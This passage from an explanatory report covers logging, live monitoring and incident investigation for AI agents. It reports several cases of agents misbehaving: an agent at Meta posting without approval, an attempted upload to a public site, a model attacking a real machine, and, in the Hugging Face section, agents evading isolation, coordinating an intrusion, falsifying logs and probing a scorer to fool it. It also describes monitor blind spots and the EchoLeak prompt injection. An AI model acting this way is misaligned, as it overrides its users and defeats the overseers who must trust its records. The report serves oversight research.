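Some of these readers need only totals, such as a regulator who wants to know how widely companies use hiring agents. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking for figures such as usage by sector, intended use, and how much AI applications use tools. They point out that the UK's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Totals can still be commercially sensitive, because competitors can see from them where demand is growing. If reporting is voluntary, companies with a lot to hide may report less than others.

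Researchers who study how agents go wrong need transcripts, but usually not names. Removing names from a transcript often fails to hide the person, because the remaining details can identify them. For example, a résumé with no name on it may still describe the only Finnish-speaking marine biologist in Graz. Under EU law, data with the names removed generally remain personal data as long as there are reasonable means of linking them back to a person. Some uses do require names. A job applicant who wants a wrongful rejection corrected needs a record that is reliably linked to their name.

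The number of records matters as well as their detail, because few legitimate purposes require reading all of them. A researcher can estimate a failure rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, whether the full archive holds 100,000 or 100 million. Someone investigating a single incident needs every record of one task and hardly any others.

### The case against keeping logs

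An agent's log can be more revealing than a record of somebody's searches or chats, because it contains things that the user never typed. An agent with access to a person's mail, calendar and bank account may log a doctor's letter while looking for a train ticket. The log also records people who never chose to use an agent, such as a friend who emailed the user. Employers can use a log of who approved what, and how quickly, to rank employees. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but not to get their consent.

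The objection is that a company cannot guarantee what will happen to all this data later, even if it sincerely collects it for safety. Two recent disputes over chat logs support this objection, and agents' logs would raise the same problem with more data.

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months it had to keep them, including chats that people had deleted because they were private. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or businesses with "zero data retention" terms for OpenAI's API, under which the company does not store their inputs and outputs.

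The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but the logs remained in dispute. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the chats relevant to the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026 the district judge upheld the order, reasoning that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the chats gave users enough protection. The publishers needed evidence, and a selection made by OpenAI's own searches would have been open to suspicion. But the order also covered millions of conversations that had nothing to do with newspapers.

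Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism (October 2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy meant that creditors might want to sell its users' chats. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, as TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

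In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI (December 2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, states that user data will move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Unless the court decides otherwise, the chats of adults who confided in a companion will therefore be held by a company they did not choose.

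Many businesses had bought no-retention terms before either dispute. The OpenAI order showed the advantage of those terms, because a court can't make a company preserve chats that it never stores. But deletion can also hurt people, because in a lawsuit over a user's death, the chats may be the best evidence of what the service did. A company facing such claims would have good reason to prefer that the chats did not exist.

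A contract can forbid an AI laboratory to retain data and still be compatible with the AI Act if somebody else keeps the log. For example, a retailer could forbid the laboratory to store job applicants' résumés and have the harness write the log to the retailer's own servers. The retailer would then control the log and have to keep it for at least six months. Applicants who accused the retailer of discrimination would depend on records that only the retailer held.

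### Ways to keep less or lock it up

Monitoring without storing anything protects privacy the most, but it makes slow patterns, such as the gap between 20% and 17%, impossible to find. Storing only what the monitor flags is a compromise, but it discards the activity the monitor missed, which is usually what an investigator wants.

Aggregate analysis keeps more of the transcripts' value. Software, including language models, can read the transcripts, sort them by topic and show analysts only the totals. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, summarises conversations, groups similar ones and hides groups too small to protect the privacy of the people in them. Hiding small groups also hides rare events. If the system drops any group with fewer than 50 users, a fraud by a dozen people won't appear in the report. The deployer also has to keep the transcripts until the software has read them,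 so it needs a firm date for deleting them.

Tiered access keeps the full log but restricts who can open each part. For example, OpenTelemetry recommends a separate store for sensitive content, and a company can also require a second person to approve each opening. The system should log these openings too, because staff curiosity is a common cause of privacy breaches. Tiered access protects the log well from employees but much less from a court or a bankruptcy buyer, because the company holds all the keys and anyone who can command the company can use them.

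Independent custody deals with that weakness by splitting control of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key to an encrypted log is the number 7. A line starts at 7 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, at each step, so its height is 10 at the first step, 13 at the second and 16 at the third. The software company, the retailer and an independent custodian each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line together and find where it starts. One alone cannot, because a line from any starting point could pass through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

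If a company had stored its chats this way, a buyer of its assets would have acquired one share and unreadable data. If a retailer refused to cooperate with a discrimination claim, the custodian and the software company could open the log without the retailer's help. A court could still order two of the holders to combine their shares, which is probably right when the need is strong enough, but the custodian would have a duty to argue for the people in the log.

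The scheme doesn't stop a software company from keeping a second, unencrypted copy. The company handles the text in readable form while the agent works, so customers have to take its word, or an auditor's, that it keeps only the encrypted copy. Somebody also has to pay the custodian. The AI Act doesn't require a custodian, and a provider has little reason to volunteer for a scheme that lets others open its logs without its consent.

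## Monitoring agents as they act

To keep the firm's €6,200 in its account, a person or a program had to check the payment after the agent decided to make it and before the bank received the instruction.

### From an action to a decision

A live monitor captures an action the agent is about to take, scores how suspicious it is and compares the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, the monitor may allow the action, block it, pause the agent or ask a person to decide.

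A monitor can block an action only if the action has to wait for the monitor to check it. For example, a monitor can stop an agent's payment if the harness holds the tool call until the check is done. If the harness sends the call straight to the bank and gives the monitor a copy, the monitor can only raise an alarm after the money has left.

The simplest way to score an action is with a fixed rule. A rule that holds every payment to a new account, for example, needs only a list of past payees. It takes almost no time to run, and anyone can see why it held a payment.

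An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one from measurements such as the wording of each step, the tool called and the time taken. The software learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements, and in use it scores how far each step departs from the prediction. One odd step proves little, so the detector keeps a running total S:

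Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how surprising step t was compared with healthy runs, and κ is the amount the detector subtracts at every step so that ordinary variation does not add up. If κ is 0.5 and an agent starts to drift and scores 1.5 at each step, the total rises by 1 per step and passes a threshold of 8 at the ninth. A single step with the same score raises the total to 1, and a few ordinary steps bring it back to zero.

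A second language model can also review the proposed action, often with some of the context, and judge whether it looks acceptable. This is the only one of these methods that can apply a standard such as "the user would have wanted this".

Dubey compared the methods by introducing faults into agents that used real tools. Most of the agents were built on small language models. A model judge caught 55% of the faults and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. The judge caught every agent that had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those that had taken in corrupted content. The anomaly detector caught every agent that had taken in corrupted content, but when Dubey calibrated it on one model and moved it to another, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. A harness that changes every week could cause the same problem.

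Fixed checks outperformed the detector in a direct comparison. One check recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the detector caught 54% and flagged 17%. But these tasks had a total to recompute and a known list of required calls, which much agent work lacks. Dubey also responded to alarms by rolling the agent back to its last fact-gathering step and running it again from there. This rescued 45% of the flagged failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

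Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a live monitor that combines rules with a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read data go ahead unchecked, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts them as acceptable or dangerous. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons in writing about the actions the first flagged. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops it and asks a person.

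The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because attackers hide instructions there. This means the classifier often can't trace where a value came from. A monitor of this design would have received the firm's order to process invoices and the payment to the account ending 7702, but not the email that supplied the account number. It would have had no basis for flagging the payment unless somebody had also given it the list of past payees.

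### Which violations a live monitor can catch

Live detection works best when a single action or a running total is enough to show a breach. A call to a forbidden tool is a breach whatever happened before it. Enforcing a spending limit requires a running total, because an agent allowed to pay up to €10,000 without approval could otherwise split a €30,000 bill into four payments of €7,500.

Data leaks are harder to define. A monitor can search outgoing text for card numbers and passwords, but whether an upload is a leak often depends on where the data goes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. Before code leaves a user's machine, the classifier now also checks whether the destination is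 public, private or trusted.

Live detection is very poorly suited to bias in hiring, because the bias shows only in totals that can take years to build up. Software can update the totals every night, but there is no single rejection that it should have blocked.

Collective harm falls in between, because an indicator that covers many agents can sometimes expose it within hours. The software company could count how many of its customers pay a given account for the first time each day, to spot a thief who sends one forged invoice to many of them. Most new accounts would get one or two such payments, so the company should hold payments to an account that gets 40 in a morning. An honest supplier that has just changed banks would produce the same pattern, so the company should phone the supplier before blocking any payments.

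Other possible indicators are the number of sub-agents per task and the number of agents that suddenly start calling the same tool. All of them depend on one party seeing many agents. If the thief's targets bought their agents from 40 companies, probably only the bank that held the thief's account would notice anything odd.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a deployer's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, 10,094 in all, so only 0.94% of its alerts are correct. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them takes 841 hours a day, or about 105 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

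If a share p of all actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of harmful actions and a share f of harmless ones, then

share of alerts that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than r. Raising r from 95% to 100% would add five correct alerts a day. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alerts, and about 49% of the remaining 195 alerts would be correct.

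The deployer can't get that result just by raising the threshold, because some harmful actions score lower than some harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of the same width, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions at a false positive rate of 1% catches only about 60% at a rate of 0.01%.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed | Reviewers needed |
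|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1% false positives | 10,094 | 0.94% | 5 | 105 |
| Same monitor, threshold raised to give 0.01% | 160 | 37% | 40 | 2 |
| Better monitor, 0.01% false positives | 195 | 49% | 5 | 2 |

Claude Code's classifier shows the same trade-off, though real scores won't follow bell curves. Anthropic found that the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

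At those rates, a million actions a day would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 83 correct ones. Claude Code can tolerate this because most alarms go back to the agent, which tries something else, rather than to a person. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. That figure also depends on the tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

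Very low false positive rates are also hard to establish. To be reasonably confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run the monitor on about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. Dubey's 63 healthy runs are consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%.

The same monitor's alerts are much more likely to be correct when the fault is common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection of coding transcripts. At that rate, if the monitor catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions, about 64% of its alerts are correct.

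Reviewing alerts can be worth the money even when 99% of them are false. At €40 an hour, checking 10,094 alerts costs about €33,600 a day. If each harmful action would lose €6,200, the 95 real alerts represent €589,000 in potential losses. Reviewers who recognised only one in ten of them would still save more than they cost. The bigger problems are having to hire 105 people, delaying 9,999 harmless actions and keeping reviewers attentive when almost every alert is false.

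### What reviewers can handle

Anthropic tested how well people pay attention to approval prompts, using 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

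Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone guarding a live database would probably do better. Still, the testers did worse as a session went on, as one would expect from bored people, and this is a bad sign for any scheme that counts a click on "approve" as human oversight.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the prompts are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a request for review name the outcome at stake, ask something the reader can answer in one line, list the options and explain why the system can't decide. The request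 for the bad invoice might read, "Pay €6,200 to an account this supplier has never used? Phone the number on file first." A clerk who read that would be much more likely to stop the payment than one who saw only the supplier's name, the amount and a button.

A deployer also has to decide what happens when alerts arrive faster than people can read them. Twenty reviewers who spend five minutes on each alert can review 1,920 a day. With 10,094 coming in, they end the first day 8,174 behind, more than four days' work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This is a good rule because otherwise reviewers will read less carefully to keep up, without anyone having decided that they should.

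Sorting alerts by severity leaves fewer for people to review. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes fixed rules that sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, a 43-fold cut. But if the rules class a serious case as minor, no person looks at it. Merging alerts with the same cause is less risky. If one faulty update makes 3,000 agents fail in the same way, reviewers need only one alert. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists such merging among the open problems, along with alert fatigue and the choice of thresholds.

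Computer security has had these problems for decades without solving them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. They add that reviewing alerts about an agent may require knowledge of the field it works in, as well as experience with alerts. For example, a reviewer has to know banking to judge whether an agent's decision about a bank's client was defensible or discriminatory.

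### Delay, and when an action should wait

In March 2026, one of Meta's internal agents gave an employee bad advice, and the data exposure that followed lasted roughly two hours. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 1,440 actions in two hours.

A Meta engineer asked the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. A second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could then reach systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta put the incident in its second-highest severity class but told The Information that "no user data was mishandled".

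Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent exposed the data, but a person took the step that exposed it. A monitor that searched the agent's actions for data exposure would have found only a forum post. Requiring the agent to ask before posting anything would have prevented the incident, and faster detection would have shortened it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to decide which actions need such a rule. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and the agent's affordances, meaning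 what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

The report classifies sending a message as irreversible, alongside payments and deletions. That seems reasonable even for a forum post, because a colleague might have acted on it before the engineer could delete it.

Google DeepMind draws a similar line for its own agents. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions but want the system to block especially dangerous ones, such as a major cyberattack, before they run. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) already reviewed with a delay. They rarely watched their agents at work and mostly checked the finished result, partly because they had given the agents small, simple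 tasks. Checking afterwards is reasonable for unreleased code, but it is too late to prevent the loss from a bad payment.

Whether an action should wait for approval also depends on how much harm the delay would do. An invoice due in 30 days can wait until a clerk has phoned the supplier, so payments to new accounts are an easy case for approval. An agent that defends a network against an attack may be useless if it waits ten minutes for permission, so somebody needs to set its limits in advance. A delay can also make some actions reversible for a while. If the firm's agent queues its payments and the harness sends them at five o'clock, a slow but careful monitor has most of the day to examine them, and anyone can cancel a payment until then.

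### Costs and missing infrastructure

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale "doesn't exist yet in any mature form", although regulators and developers increasingly assume it does. A later report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, supports their claim, finding that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. The two sources are not fully independent, since Srikumar works at Partnership on AI and co-wrote its report on failure detection.

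A month after Srikumar and Nguyen wrote, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A company can therefore monitor a mass-market agent live, at least if it controls the model, the harness and the monitor. This is much harder for a bank that assembles agents from several suppliers, because it gets different records from each supplier, has to calibrate its own detectors and must find reviewers who understand the work. The complaint therefore still holds for most of the businesses it was about.

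Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flags. For example, suppose the light check adds 0.5%, and the thorough one would add 23% if it ran on all traffic but runs on only 2%. The total is then 0.5% plus 2% of 23%, or just under 1%.

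An agent's actions may cost more to judge than a model's text, because the judge often has to read a long history to understand them. According to Dubey, having a second model judge every step costs more than running the agent itself. Dubey's anomaly detector takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, including the time to collect its measurements.

Some critics would rather restrict agents than monitor them, either by limiting what they can do or by confining them to a sandbox, a closed environment from which they cannot affect anything else. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures that somebody predicted, but a spending cap also limits the loss from a fault no one predicted, and writing fixed rules for a monitor takes as much foresight as designing a sandbox. Monitoring is more useful for harm that agents can do within their restrictions.

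### Results from developers' own agents

The largest published figures come from AI companies that monitor the agents they use for their own research and engineering. Much of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so the figures are better evidence of alert volumes than of how much harm the companies prevented.

Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents running at any one time in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. Spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. Instead, a second stage of software filters out most of the flags. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a monitor that checks both prompts and replies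 covered only about half of the text from agents' harnesses.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs by the company's internal coding agents went to further review. They treat such numbers as a sign that companies are handing the review of AI over to AI. That is fair, but a low share does not by itself mean that oversight is poor. In the worked example, a perfect monitor would send people only the 100 harmful actions, or 0.01% of the total, but a useless monitor could also send them 100 actions.

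Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on a million completed coding tasks. Shah and Flynn found that most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread an instruction or been too eager to reach the user's goal, not from hostile intent. The team used the results to build a live monitor that watches an agent called Gemini Spark for problems such as unintended data deletion. Starting with old transcripts is sensible because false alarms at that stage don't interrupt anyone.

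Detection can still take months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, from January, until August.

None of these numbers measures how much the monitors miss. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees have flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output that they monitor and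 the share of test attacks that reach human review. The second figure could be far lower than the share of attacks that the monitor flags. If a monitor flags 95% of test attacks and the later filters pass on a fifth of those, people see 19% of the attacks.

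## Reconstructing what happened from the logs

When the supplier calls, the firm knows that it has lost €6,200. If the software company kept good logs, there is also a trace of the task. An investigator has to work out from this evidence what went wrong and who could have prevented it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. But investigators can borrow most of the procedure from older fields, such as aviation and computer security.

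### From the loss to the first mistake

The investigator first establishes what the harm was and when it happened. Suppose an agent paid a supplier's invoice incorrectly, and the supplier called three weeks later. The bank's record shows the minute the money left, so it is a better guide than the date of the complaint. The search should start at the last invoice from this supplier that the agent paid correctly, because comparing the two runs will show what had changed.

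The next step is to secure the records, and there may be little time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its policies. Under a 30-day limit, the firm would have nine days left when the supplier called. The investigator should ask the software company, the bank and the mail host to preserve their records at once. Someone also has to copy the agent's instructions, settings and memory before an engineer repairs it.

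The investigator then joins the logs, using the trace ID for those inside the software company. The bank never received that ID, so the investigator has to match its record by amount, account number and payment reference. Matching by amount alone is risky, because the firm may have paid two invoices of €6,200 that week. The mail host can find the forged email by the message ID in its header.

Before sorting the joined entries by time, the investigator must correct for differences between the parties' clocks. Suppose the harness sent the payment request at 09:14:31 and received the bank's reply at 09:14:33, but the bank recorded the payment at 09:13:52. By the bank's clock, the agent paid the invoice before it had read the email. The bank must have recorded the payment between the request and the reply, so its clock was 39 to 41 seconds behind the harness's. The investigator can use this difference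 to correct the bank's other entries from that morning.

Once the events are in order, the investigator looks for the agent's earliest step that a careful clerk with the same instructions would not have taken. The agent was right to read the email and match the order. It first went wrong when it told the sub-agent to check only that the company was genuine.

This is still only a possible cause. The business register doesn't list bank accounts, so a sub-agent with better instructions might have replied that it could not confirm the account, and the agent might have paid anyway. The rule allowing payments below €10,000 without approval also predated the task, so no step in the trace would stand out as the moment the task went wrong.

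### Testing causes by replay

In a replay, the investigator restores the agent to a point in the recorded run, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. The payment service must be simulated, or the replay may send the thief another payment.

To test whether the agent relied on the sub-agent's check, the investigator restores the agent to the moment when the sub-agent replied. In 100 replays, the agent gets the original reply, that the supplier is genuine, and in another 100 it is told that the company exists but the account could not be confirmed. If the agent pays 97 times in the first set and 94 times in the second, the difference could easily be chance, and the check had little effect on the payment. If it pays only 10 times in the second set, the misdirected check was a real cause of the loss.

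One replay of each kind would not be enough, because a model's output is partly random. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 replays, and it takes about 300 replays to bring that chance below 5%. At that rate, an agent that pays 400 invoices a day would make the error about four times a day.

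Rerunning a model on the same input can produce different text even when the random choice of words is switched off. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. A server that handles many customers' requests together may change the order depending on how busy it is. When two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

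The agent's surroundings also change. The register may have updated its entry, and the laboratory may have retired the model. The investigator can replace live tools with the replies stored in the log, but only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent emails the supplier only in the replay, the log contains no reply, so somebody has to invent one, and the result depends partly on what they write. If other agents took part in the original run, the investigator has to replay them as well or keep their messages fixed, even when those messages no longer make sense.

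Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that only work together. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI's investigation of the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI concluded that several changes had seemed beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who reversed each change separately might have wrongly ruled out all of them.

An easier test is to ask the model. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine during a security exercise that should have had no internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that when Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.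 It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an outsider, which is consistent with the transcript, where the model considered that possibility in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. The transcript is better evidence than the answers because a model doesn't remember a finished run unless somebody gives it the text, so what it says later is closer to a new guess than to a recollection.

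The investigator determines responsibility last. Replays may show that several changes would each have stopped the payment, such as a rule that held payments to new accounts or an instruction to phone the supplier. Replays can't show who should have made those changes, so the investigator also needs the history of the agent's settings and the contract between the firm and the software company.

### Evidence outside the log

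Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the particular task and the tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They use "cognitive" only as a label and do not assume that an agent thinks as people do.

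The misdirected payment has causes in all three groups. The agent's instructions did not mention new accounts, a thief had forged the email, and the agent had the new account number in its input but did not treat it as a warning. To address these causes, the software company can rewrite the instructions, the firm can filter its mail better, and the laboratory can train the model to be more suspicious of changed account numbers.

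Logs alone are rarely enough to choose between such causes. Investigators also need a history of changes to the model and the harness, the exact version and settings in use, and sometimes access to the system so they can run it again. They also need to know how the agent's tools worked and what state they were in before, during and after the incident, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. For example, the bank's payment service may return a warning when a payee's name doesn't match the account number. If the harness discarded that warning before logging the reply, investigators would learn of it only from the bank's documentation or staff.

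Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. A patch for one of these faults might not fix the other. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the model's reasoning, the prompts it received along the way and the details of Microsoft's defences.

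Most of this evidence belongs to the companies whose products are under suspicion. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to set up secure ways for outside investigators to examine their systems, on the developer's premises if necessary. OpenAI allowed such an investigation in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI later published a technical report, which, together with Hugging Face's own account,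 shows who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | Where the sign came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet | An internal OpenAI team | Agents were still using such boards in June |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's research network | A security tool's alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
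| 5 July | An internal service had failed | A monitoring alert | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| By mid-July | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's security data, which a language model had sorted | Hugging Face removed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Odd requests involving internal accounts | A security tool's alert | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
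| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside | The preserved files and Hugging Face's records | The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident |

Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face staff used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and built a timeline in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

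OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they recorded the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

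OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and 23 days after the 27 June alert. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

The agents wrote about their plans at length, so the evidence was in OpenAI's transcripts from the start. But OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of the coding agents its staff used, and had monitored research runs like these much less. The company reports that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the test probably overstates the monitor's performance, because the incident was famous and the testers knew what to look for.

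Reading more of the logs would not have been enough. In June, staff saw the alert, worked out that agents were using an improvised message board, and let the test continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the board's significance. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the June mistake better than more logging would, because uncertainty is no longer a reason to let a test continue.

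### What the outside investigators could establish

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

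Even with this access, the investigators had incomplete transcripts. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

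In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record to show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs or runs, but an investigator who relied only on OpenAI's account would have had less reason to look for false entries.

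Investigators could not use replay on the model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. This was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it removed the best means of testing why the attack happened. Keeping a sealed copy in an isolated laboratory might have contained the model while still allowing researchers to test it.

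The accounts also disagree about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Stealing answers and studying the scorer can involve the same actions, so action logs alone could not establish the motive. METR's explanation fits more of the evidence, though it depends on the agents' written reasoning and on how well AI analysts summarised that reasoning.

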